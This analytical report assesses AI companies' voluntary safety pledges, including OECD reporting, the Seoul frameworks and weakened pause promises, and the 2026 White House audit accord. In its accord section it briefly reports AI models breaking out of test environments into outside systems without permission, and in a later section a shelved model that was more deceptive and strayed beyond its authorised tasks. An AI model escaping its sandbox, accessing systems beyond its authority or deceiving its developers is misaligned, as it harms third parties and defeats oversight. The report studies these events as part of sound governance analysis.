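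The OECD may remove an organisation from the list if it goes more than a year without reporting, gives inaccurate information or acts inconsistently with its report. The first ground is easy to apply. The other two depend on someone discovering the problem, and although the OECD may ask for unpublished supporting material, nobody is responsible for checking.

### Who reported

Thirteen companies had promised to take part when the framework opened, according to Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code* (2025). Twelve were among the first 19 organizations to report, as listed in OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency*. The thirteenth, Amazon, reported later in 2025. Follow-through was 92 percent in the first batch and 100 percent by the end of the year.

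This is one of the clearest records of AI companies keeping a disclosure promise, but the promise was easy to keep. The first deadline came less than ten weeks after the launch, so most of these companies had probably already decided what to submit. They could also choose how much to disclose.

Many other developers never promised to report. By late November 2025 there were 24 reports, and Bogen and colleagues list only six of the 16 White House signatories among the organisations that submitted them: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce. Meta had not submitted one, nor had more than half of the 17 organisations on the task force that helped develop the framework. Nine of the reporting organisations were Japanese, and one was a preparatory school in South Korea, whose report had 14 pages compared with 10 in Anthropic's.

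The second round attracted more pledges, but a smaller share of them led to a report by the first cut-off. The OECD launched a simpler version of the reporting framework in May 2026, aimed partly at small firms. OECD (2026) lists more than 50 organisations that had pledged to use it, including OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral, but not Meta or Anthropic. Organisations that wanted to be in the next analysis had until 1 September.

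The OECD's *Inside AI risk management* counts 31 reports submitted between June and September. Even if all of them came from organisations that had pledged, at most about 60 percent of those organisations had reported by then. The OECD has since moved the cut-off for its analysis to 15 January 2027, so the final rate could be much higher.

### What the reports contain

Bogen and colleagues read the 24 reports from 2025, surveyed 110 people and interviewed some of those involved. They found that most answers were general and hard to verify. Organisations often did not make clear whether they were describing current practices or plans. Many described testing programmes, but few gave figures, such as error rates, that would show how well the tests worked.

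The wording of the questions was partly responsible. Many asked whether an organisation did something but not how, so a company could answer a question about privacy by saying it had a privacy policy. Some leading developers mostly linked to documents they had already published. Bogen and colleagues observe that companies under heavy public scrutiny, which had the resources to answer in detail, sometimes gave less detail than others. Links also make it hard to track changes over time, because a company can edit the linked page after submitting its report.

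The reports were also difficult to compare. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten mixed these with details of particular models, and one focused on its models. Readers therefore can't easily tell whether one company tests more carefully than another. University of Tokyo researchers interviewed 11 participants and heard objections to a proposal to rank or score the reports.

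The OECD's *How are AI developers managing risks?*, an earlier analysis, covered the first 20 reports. Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?*, notes that the analysis found wide variation, partly because the form was so unstructured, and that European Union legislation was influencing how companies govern AI. If a company adopted a practice to comply with European law, its report is evidence of the law's effect and only weak evidence of the code's.

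Reporting may still have changed some companies' behaviour. Bogen and colleagues found that filling in the questionnaire could help an organisation clarify who was responsible for what and notice gaps in its policies. This is plausible, particularly for smaller firms with less developed procedures, but the evidence comes largely from the organisations themselves and from people who work with the framework.

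The 2026 version combines tick-boxes with written answers, so it is possible to count how many organisations report a given practice. The OECD's *Governing agentic AI* makes this count for AI agents, which can carry out tasks with some independence. Of the 31 organisations, 26 build or use agents, and 20 of those reported specific ways of identifying the risks. Only eight described assessing the whole system, including the tools an agent can use and the data it can reach. As with the White House commitments, the numbers are lower for more demanding questions.

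Bogen and colleagues recommend that companies disclose which parts of their reports an outsider has audited, when, and with what findings. Neither the 2023 commitments nor the OECD framework requires an audit. There were no deadlines for audits until the White House accord of 2026.

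## The Seoul AI safety commitments and the promises to pause

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments obtained a set of pledges from AI companies, including one to hold back dangerous models, which was not among the White House commitments. The sixteen original signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, Mistral from France and Zhipu (now called Z.ai) from China, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). Four more companies joined later.

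### What the companies promised

The full text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), has eight numbered commitments and a deadline. Its main promises were to:

- publish a safety framework on severe risks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025;
- set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable, and assess whether models had crossed them;
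- "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards could not keep its risks below the thresholds.

The list includes a promise to disclose information, a promise to follow a practice, and a promise of restraint. The same companies made all of them on the same day, which makes it easier to compare how well each kind lasted.

Each company chose its own thresholds, with advice from governments "as appropriate", and judged for itself whether a model had crossed them. The text did not name anyone to check those judgments. It also allowed companies to change their approach as the science developed, as long as they published the changes and their reasons. A company could therefore weaken its framework without clearly breaking its commitments.

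### Who published a framework

The Midas Project (2025), an American watchdog group, graded the original signatories shortly after the deadline. Anthropic got the highest grade, a B-, and six companies got an F. According to the summary of the results in ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), six companies had fully met the commitments, four had partly met them and six had fallen short. xAI, for example, had released only a draft. It said it would publish a revised version within three months, but did not do so until August.

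METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, listed twelve published frameworks in its *Frontier AI Safety Policies* in late 2025. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. The other six signatories had published nothing that METR counted.

| Count | Companies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fully met the commitments by the deadline | 6 of 16 | 38% |
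| Fully or partly met them by the deadline | 10 of 16 | 63% |
| Had a framework in late 2025, original signatories | 10 of 16 | 63% |
| Had a framework in late 2025, all signatories | 12 of 20 | 60% |

The total was still twelve companies in early 2026, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund). Mistral and Z.ai still had no framework in June 2026, according to the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a scorecard from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI. Both companies build capable general-purpose models, so they can't easily argue that the promise did not apply to them. Inflection also has no framework, but it has a better excuse because it lost most of its staff to Microsoft before it signed.

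The 60 percent rate is well below the near-complete reporting under the development goals and the G7 code. A framework takes more work than a questionnaire, and it commits the company to something. The rate also slightly overstates the companies' response to the commitments, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, already had frameworks when they signed. Of the thirteen original signatories that had to write one from scratch, seven (54 percent) had done so by late 2025.

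There is fairly good evidence that the pledge made some companies act. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft all published their frameworks in the first ten days of February 2025, just before the Paris summit. They might have published something eventually, but the timing is hard to explain without the deadline.

### What the frameworks contained

A company could publish a framework without making the harder promises. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found that nine of the twelve frameworks had thresholds for dangerous abilities, nine gave conditions for halting a model's release, and eight gave conditions for halting its development. Only six gave both kinds of halting conditions: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and the Emirati company G42. The Seoul text covered both development and deployment, so by this count 30 percent of the twenty signatories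 had written the full restraint promise into their own policies.

METR recorded whether a feature was present, but not how strong it was. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded the same number of frameworks in detail and found that a company that adopted the best existing practice in every area would score 54 percent, three times the median. The median was therefore about 18 percent. The commitments were often too vague to tell whether a company had kept them, which was also the main complaint about the White House commitments.

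### How Anthropic's promise to pause changed

Anthropic published the first of these frameworks, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy matched levels of dangerous ability with required safeguards. For example, if a model could significantly help people with basic scientific training make biological weapons, Anthropic had to apply stricter protections against misuse and theft. If the required safeguards were not ready in time, Anthropic would pause.

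Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still called this "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models that could cause a catastrophe, unless its safeguards would keep the risks acceptable. But the promise had included an exception from the start. Williams and Freund, who work on AI governance, trace how that exception grew. The table combines their account with Anthropic's own record of the policy's versions.

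| Version | Date | Position on pausing |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Would pause if safeguards were not ready, but might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency" caused by a reckless rival |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Might also lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass a threshold without equivalent ones |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Dropped the general promise to pause and made specific promises to delay depend on competitors |
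| 3.1 | April 2026 | Added that Anthropic remained free to pause whenever it saw fit |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | Kept an appendix of commitments that depend on competitors |

Anthropic applied the stricter protections when they were first needed, in May 2025. It was unsure whether its models had crossed the threshold and acted as a precaution, according to its explanation of version 3.0 (Anthropic, 2026). This is one of the clearest cases of an AI company keeping a conditional promise about its practices. That same month, however, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers its security had to stop, a change it called a minor revision.

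Another threshold covered AI that could do AI research. Under version 2.2, if a model could fully replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, the company had to make a detailed case that it had reduced the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that its latest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not reached this threshold, but that it was getting harder to be sure (Anthropic (2026), its log of policy updates). Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed the threshold and kept only a higher one, for a model that could compress two years of recent AI progress into one.

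Anthropic relaxed the requirement just as it was about to apply. That timing matters to a forecaster, even though the company had published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 anyway.

### The new conditions

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic promises to keep its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse and to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. The more demanding safeguards, such as security strong enough to keep hostile governments from stealing a model, are now industry-wide recommendations, and Anthropic wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

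Anthropic will still delay a highly capable model in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all competitors with such models have strong safeguards, it will wait until its own are at least as good.

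The second condition is difficult to meet because one careless competitor is enough to cancel it. Suppose there are four competitors and each has a 70 percent chance of having strong safeguards, independently of the others. The probability that all four do is

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.24,

or 24 percent. Anthropic also needs strong evidence that they do, which could be hard to get from companies that keep their security secret. And as with Australia's conditional climate pledge, the party that made the promise decides whether its condition has been met.

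Williams and Freund describe the change as a new starting point. Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards that it could lower if rivals did not match them. It now starts with weaker safeguards and will raise them if rivals raise theirs, or if it has a clear lead. The two policies could lead to the same result when everyone has good information. But when nobody knows what the others are doing, Anthropic is more likely to go ahead than it was under the old policy, which favoured caution.

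### Was the change justified?

Anthropic's main reason was a collective action problem. If it stopped while less careful companies continued, those companies would set the pace of development, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. It added that its tests were too uncertain to persuade outsiders that a threshold had been crossed, that American politics had turned against regulation, and that one company might not be able to build some of the safeguards alone. It could have defined the future safeguards loosely enough to make compliance easy, but thought this would undermine the policy's purpose.

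Much of this reasoning was available in 2023. Competition was already an obvious problem, and a promise to pause regardless of rivals was valuable mainly because it addressed that problem. But the expected burden of safeguards had changed since then. Early safeguards had proved manageable, while the next ones looked very demanding. Downs and colleagues' argument about the depth of treaties predicts this pattern.

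Critics on the Future of Life Institute's panel judged the change harshly, and one wrote that "Anthropic’s retreat on its safety framework has undermined safety frameworks across the board". Williams and Freund also worried at first, because a company that breaks a promise to pause attracts public criticism and perhaps a regulator's attention, while one that publishes a report admitting to high risk and then releases the model may attract much less. They feared that other companies would copy the retreat but not the new reports.

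They became more positive after studying the policy. They thought that if Anthropic had kept the old promise, it would probably have used the exception and argued that its own contribution to the risk was small, even if it wasn't. The old policy also gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. It seemed better to them to drop the promise openly than to keep one the company would not follow.

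This is a good defence of Anthropic's honesty in 2026, but Williams and Freund also say they already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause. If they were right, the original promise was weaker than many readers believed, and Anthropic had done little to correct them.

Anthropic has a better record on the modest goals that replaced its promise to pause. It met two by April 2026, one of which was to launch several ambitious security projects. On 6 October it completed another, an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards, almost three months before the target date (Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026)). Anthropic chose these goals and judged the results itself, though it had said it was only moderately confident of meeting the October goal.

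### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, let the company release a model only if the remaining risk was "medium" or lower, and keep developing it only if that risk was "high" or lower. The second version, from April 2025, still requires safeguards before OpenAI releases a model with highly dangerous abilities. But OpenAI may now adjust its requirements in response to what other developers release. To do so, it must acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than theirs, and conclude that the overall risk of severe harm will not rise. These conditions are stricter than a general right to match competitors, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them, and its leaders can overrule its internal safety advisers.

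In 2024 Google DeepMind said it would pause a model's release or development, or take other precautions, if the model approached a dangerous level before safeguards were ready. The institute's reviewers concluded that later revisions had effectively voided this promise. Version 3.1, from April 2026, recommends a level of security for each dangerous ability and requires an internal review before release, but it is unclear who could stop a release that senior executives wanted.

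In its earlier framework, Meta promised more bluntly that if a model reached the critical risk threshold and the company could not reduce the risk, "we will stop development". In April 2026, Meta replaced it with a longer framework that added the risk of humans losing control of AI and described testing in more detail. The reviewers praised its analysis of threats but found that Meta, too, had retreated from its promise to pause. The new framework also gave the board no power over decisions to release a model.

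Google DeepMind and Meta both revised their frameworks within two months of Anthropic's change, as Williams and Freund had feared. Both companies may already have been drafting their revisions, and OpenAI had added its clause about competitors ten months before Anthropic's version 3.0. The companies faced the same competition, so similar revisions do not show that one caused another.

### The AI Safety Index

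The institute's Summer 2026 index is the broadest recent scorecard of AI companies. It covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026. Staff collected public documents and sent each company a survey, which five completed. Seven outside experts then graded the areas they knew best, using their own judgment to weight the indicators. The institute averaged their grades for each area and then averaged the six areas. On its scale, an A is 4.0 and a C is 2.0.

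| Company | Overall | Safety frameworks | Information sharing | Plans for controlling future AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B- | B+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | B- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | B- | D |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | C- | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | D- | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D- | D | F |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F |
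| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | D- | F |

One passage in the index gives OpenAI a C+, but the index's grade table and scoring scale both indicate a C. Every company did better at sharing information than at planning how to control future AI, which fits the pattern in the White House scorecard. The gap is only suggestive, because planning for control requires solutions to problems that nobody has solved.

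The index also listed Anthropic and Meta as having substantially put their frameworks into practice two years after Seoul, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as still in progress. Anthropic's status came from its own survey answer. The institute says it cannot independently verify what companies tell it, so this is weaker evidence than the count of published documents.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned their promises to pause, which is the most important finding about restraint. A forecaster could score this as zero of four promises remaining intact. The other two companies that METR found to have both halting conditions, Microsoft and G42, were not in the index.

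The panel was not neutral. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned for stronger action on AI risk and that several of the reviewers share its concerns. Mistral complained that the method penalised companies for letting customers run and modify models themselves. Both points are reasons for caution about the grades, especially those that depend on what a reviewer considers adequate. They matter less for the finding about pauses, which anyone can check by comparing the old frameworks with the new ones.

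None of the four companies is known to have ignored its original promise when that promise clearly required a pause. Anthropic said in February 2026 that the situation it feared, in which it would have to stop while careless rivals went ahead, had not yet arisen. The companies changed their promises before anyone could test them fully, so counting only open violations would show a perfect record and miss those changes.

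In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. But each wanted several companies and countries, including the United States and China, to stop together on verifiable terms. None offered to pause before the others, and the proposals did not define what would start or end a pause.

### Models that companies held back

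Companies have still held back models since weakening their promises. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that OpenAI had cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. According to the Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do.

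Two months later Anthropic announced that it would delay its next frontier model by six weeks so that researchers could strengthen safeguards against unauthorised hacking (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Chief executive Dario Amodei said the delay could last longer if he was not satisfied with progress by January.

Both decisions count against the view that AI companies will always release a model as soon as they can. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after finishing most of the expensive work, even though cancelling could help its competitors. The decision is also hard to dismiss as publicity, since a company gains little from telling customers that its new model was deceptive.

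But these sacrifices were much smaller than those the Seoul text described. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, about a month after the shelved model was due. Anthropic's pause applied to the general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). A company that delays a release can keep training the model and using it internally, which it could not do under a promise to stop development.

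*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose on the news. Shares move for many reasons, but if investors see a short delay as a sign of good management, that delay is a poor test of whether the company would accept a long and costly one.

It is also doubtful that the old pledges caused either decision. OpenAI's explanation referred to its standards for alignment, which was not one of the three main risk categories in its published framework (biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself). Anthropic had removed cyber operations from its voluntary policy in version 3.0, and they were still absent from version 3.2 in April, so the policy probably did not require it to delay its model over hacking safeguards.

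Both companies had other reasons to be careful. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 model within days of its public release, citing national security, and later restricted an OpenAI model. A company that has seen the government withdraw a product may prefer to fix the next one before releasing it. Anthropic was also facing growing criticism from AI safety researchers and campaigners when it announced its delay.

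A forecaster should therefore treat a short delay and an indefinite halt as separate events. Leading companies have sometimes postponed a release by weeks to fix a known problem, but none has yet stopped developing its most capable models indefinitely because it could not make them safe.

### From voluntary frameworks to law

The frameworks may have had their largest effect through legislation. Anthropic says that the principles behind them helped shape the European Union's rules for AI and new laws in California and New York. Williams and Freund agree that the frameworks served as a foundation. Wildeford described the same route for aviation safety standards.

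California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. The framework must explain how the company sets thresholds for catastrophic risk, tests whether its models have crossed them, and applies safeguards. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. New York's RAISE Act and a bill in Illinois, SB 315, have similar requirements.

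The European Union's AI Act is binding, but companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. Signatories must define measurable levels of risk for each danger, including at least one level that the model has not reached. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral signed the code, xAI signed only its chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Mistral had no public framework in June 2026, so signing the code did not guarantee that a company would publish one.

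| | Seoul commitments | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework | Promised | Required by law |
| Follow the framework | Promised | Required by law |
| Who chooses the thresholds | The company | The company |
| Stop if safeguards are inadequate | Promised | Only if the company's own framework says so |

The laws made publication more complete among the companies they cover. As the American and European deadlines approached, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published fuller or updated frameworks, according to the Future of Life Institute. The four companies in its index without a framework were all Chinese or European. Publication after 2025 is poor evidence of voluntary follow-through because the American developers no longer had much choice. Most of them do deserve credit for publishing a first version before the law required it.

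Some companies now also separate their legal duties from their voluntary promises. Anthropic publishes a Frontier Compliance Framework, which is meant to satisfy regulators, alongside its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. The compliance framework uses thresholds of fifty deaths and $1 billion, and it covers cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The voluntary policy addresses more extreme dangers, such as threats to human existence. Readers need to check both documents to know what Anthropic has promised.

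Requiring companies to follow their own frameworks could also discourage ambitious promises. If a company puts a promise to stop development in the document it files under California law, breaking that promise may be illegal, so its lawyers would have good reason to soften the wording or move it elsewhere. Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind all revised their policies in the four months after SB 53 took effect. Anthropic gave other reasons for its change, and the timing could be a coincidence. Still, legislators who want firm promises may have to set some of the thresholds themselves.

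## The 2026 White House Joint Commitment and its audit deadlines

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed new voluntary commitments at the White House. The document is called both the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, explain that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI. All the companies except xAI had also signed the 2023 commitments. Amazon and Microsoft, two of the first signatories in 2023, did not sign the new ones.

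The accord adds two things that the 2023 commitments lacked: outside audits and, since December, deadlines.

### The incidents behind the accord

Several AI companies had recently disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computer systems. Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered outside systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI also disclosed testing incidents (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). OpenAI also faced a class-action lawsuit over a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

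On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI staff had raised security concerns months before the Hugging Face break-in. According to Duball's account of that report in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, executives had pressed for faster testing, and the company did not carry out adequate security checks.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had been the most prominent advocate of slowing frontier development. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei signed the accord but called it only "a start". None of the accord's four points limits how fast a company may develop its models.

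### What the companies agreed to

The accord calls for four "layers of controls and audits", which Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes at length. Each company should have:

1. internal controls that "monitor the capabilities and alignment of their models during training and deployment", covering cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that ensure models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways";
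2. an internal team with the power to make sure that those controls work and that the company fixes any problems;
3. an "independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess whether the controls are "operating as intended";
4. an "independent committee of the board of directors" to oversee this work and receive reports from the internal teams and the auditors.

Large banks organise their risk controls in a similar way. All four points are promises about company practices, and none of them requires a company to publish anything or to hold back a model that fails a test.

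The third point has the same weakness as the certification of chemical plants. The auditor checks whether the controls do what the company intended, which may be very little. Suppose a company scans one in every hundred of its AI agents' tasks for signs of hacking. The company could pass the audit because the scanner works perfectly, even though nobody checks the other 99.

The fourth point may be the most useful. If the New York Times report is right, OpenAI had staff who saw the danger but couldn't make executives act on it. Under the accord, an auditor or an internal team can take a warning directly to board members who do not run the company. How much this helps depends on how independent those members are. Mark Zuckerberg, for example, controls most of the shareholder votes at Meta, so he can replace directors who resist him.

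### A task force without legal powers

Trump called the accord "morally binding". According to Duball, the White House announced no way of enforcing it. Trump did say he was considering a 10-person board to police the safety of AI tools, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon*.

Trump gave the follow-up to a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The task force has no statutory authority, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026). In October it began work and told AI companies to report incidents, warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026). It is unclear what the task force could do to a company that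 ignored the warning.

### The deadlines

The September text gave no dates. On 3 December the task force met the six signatories, and the White House published a timetable that evening. SpaceX, xAI's parent company, represented xAI at the meeting. The first two columns of the table come from Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| Deadline | Promise | What an outsider could check |
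|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Only what the company says about the team |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Whether the company or the auditor confirms it |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | Whether the roadmap exists and what it contains |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | The standards, if the company publishes them |
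| 31 January 2027 | Try to have an independent committee of the board meet and check compliance | Whether the company reports a meeting |

Only the roadmap is clearly a disclosure promise. A company could keep the other four promises, or break them, without the public finding out.

The promise about the board is also weaker than the rest. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying the companies "will aim to" have the committee meet by the end of January. If a company's committee first met in March, the company could still say it had aimed for January. It is unclear whether the six companies will share one set of minimum standards or each write their own.

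Reports differ on whether the audit deadlines are binding. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, says they are, but adds that nobody knows what will happen to a company that misses one. Stan calls the pledges voluntary, which is the better description while no penalty is known.

The first deadline came four weeks after the meeting. The companies may have chosen it for work they had nearly finished, as may have happened with the G20's short deadlines. Anthropic and OpenAI had both announced arrangements with outside evaluators before the meeting, and the accord allows an "auditor or evaluator". If those arrangements count, the two companies could meet the auditor deadline without doing anything new.

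The other four signatories are therefore the better test of whether the accord changes anything, at least where they had no comparable arrangement before. But six companies are too few to give a reliable rate.

The timetable also has no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. By 1 January, all six companies could have hired an auditor as promised without anyone having audited a model.

### Who the auditors work for

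Each company will apparently choose and pay its own auditor, since it is to "partner with" one under the accord and "hire" one under the December statement. Neither the White House nor the companies have said what the auditors may see or whether anyone will publish their findings. Under the accord, the auditors report to the board committee, and Zuckerberg described the same arrangement to reporters after the signing.

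A company that picks its auditor can pick a lenient one. Financial auditors have the same conflict of interest, but they work under legal standards and can lose their licences, while AI auditors are not licensed.

Anthropic and OpenAI have been more specific about the evaluators they already work with. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six staff from METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, much the same access as Anthropic's own employees. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

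| | Auditors under the accord | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's four assessors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Not announced | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each assessor |
| Who gets the findings | The board committee; publication not announced | The public | The public |
| What the company can remove | Not announced | Narrow redactions | Confidential information |
| Can the company stop or delay a report? | Not announced | It has no veto | It can ask for a delay |

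An embedded evaluator with broad access may be able to see whether staff objected to a model's release and whether the company ran the tests it described. Someone who only tests the finished model can't see these things. The researchers who scored the 2023 commitments had only published documents.

Anthropic compared the METR staff to the examiners whom bank regulators station inside large banks. The METR staff have similar access, but they depend on Anthropic's consent, while bank examiners work for the government and can demand documents by law. The arrangement is closer to the OECD's bribery reviews, in which the party under review also has no veto.

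The right to redact is reasonable, because a report on security could help an attacker. But a company could also use this right to remove embarrassing findings and call them confidential. Readers can better judge whether it has done so if the report marks each redaction and gives the reason.

Even a short delay could be harmful because companies replace their models so quickly. If a report on a model comes out two months late, customers may adopt the model before they can read about its faults, and the company can reply that the next version has fixed them.

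Anthropic's other evaluators have less access than METR and more limited rights to publish, so it matters which kind of evaluator a company counts as its auditor under the accord. METR works with both companies, which should make its findings easier to compare, but a mistake in its methods could affect both sets of reports.

### Three other pledges from 2026

AI companies made at least three other sets of promises in 2026. The first came from a February summit in New Delhi, where Indian and foreign developers agreed to share anonymised statistics on how people use AI and to improve the testing of models in different languages and cultural settings. These commitments have little to do with severe risks, set no numerical targets, and assign no outside body to check compliance.

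The Paris Declaration on AI safety and security covers much more than the White House accord. Nine governments and nine companies signed it on 9 November, according to the official text (Government of the Netherlands, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI are the only companies that signed both. Hugging Face also signed in Paris, but Google, Meta, Nvidia, xAI and the United States did not.

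The declaration has no deadlines or numerical measures, but signatories do promise "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" under the oversight of national authorities, with independent evaluation. The standards are those that the authorities have set or recognised, so the promise requires very little in a country without such standards. Developers agree to support outside evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing arrangements, so a company that gives evaluators little access today could argue that it may continue to.

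Two of the Paris promises could be valuable if the signatories carry them out. They agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format, which would fix one of the main problems with companies' reports under the G7 code. Developers also promised to build mechanisms that can shut down their models, including during training and internal use, and an evaluator could test these with a drill. However, the declaration does not say when a company must stop, so this promise is weaker than what the companies had agreed to in Seoul.

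The signatories committed to sharing information about incidents but were vague about how. They recognised the value of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help".

The Dumfries House Principles, announced in December, are even vaguer. King Charles III had invited AI developers and others to a meeting in Scotland two months earlier, and the Ditchley Foundation, a British nonprofit, drafted the text. Signatories include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI. The ten principles include building models that are "safe, honest and transparent by design" and keeping humans in control. LaCasse mentions no deadline, no way to measure compliance and no one to check it, and says it is unclear whether the principles bind anyone. It is hard to imagine evidence that would prove a company had broken a principle such as respect for human dignity.

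Of the four pledges, only the White House accord has a public timetable with specific dates for severe risks. The Paris Declaration promises more openness. A company that kept both pledges would have audited controls and published evaluations, but only Anthropic and OpenAI have made both.

### Arguments over self-regulation

The accord has supporters outside the industry. Londono, of the libertarian Cato Institute, calls it "in many ways a positive step" in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026), but notes that other questions about governing frontier AI remain open. Vice President Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles's *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026).

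Trump argued that frontier models are so complex that outsiders would struggle to inspect them. This is partly right, since few people outside the companies know how to test such models well. But METR and the other assessors are outsiders, and Anthropic and OpenAI evidently think they can inspect the models. A government could hire people with the same skills, or require companies to give them access. Complexity is a better argument against detailed technical rules, which could soon be out of date.

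Supporters can also point out that Congress has not agreed on a law. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technological change had made an earlier House task force's proposals obsolete. A one-page accord is much quicker to write, but setting dates still took more than two months, and the first audit results have no date. Trump also opposes federal legislation, so the lack of a law is partly his choice. California has shown that legislators can require companies to follow a safety framework while leaving the technical details to the companies.

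Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that safety is how companies earn trust, which implies that self-interest will lead them to look after it. This argument is most convincing for failures that customers notice. A customer can tell when a model gives bad answers, but the victims of a break-in may have no dealings with the company whose model attacked them. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, argued that a race between developers drives unsafe decisions, that the public suffers the consequences, and that only "robust legal liability, regulation" and a change in the race itself would reduce the risks.

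Liability also has limits, because a lawsuit begins after the damage is done and a large enough disaster could cost more than any company can pay. Courts have barely begun to decide who is responsible when an AI agent breaks the law, and Anthropic told prospective investors that it might face "significant and unpredictable legal claims". Audits and liability would work better together than either would alone, because an audit could find a weak control before anyone gets hurt, and a company that expects to pay for damage has more reason to want an honest auditor.

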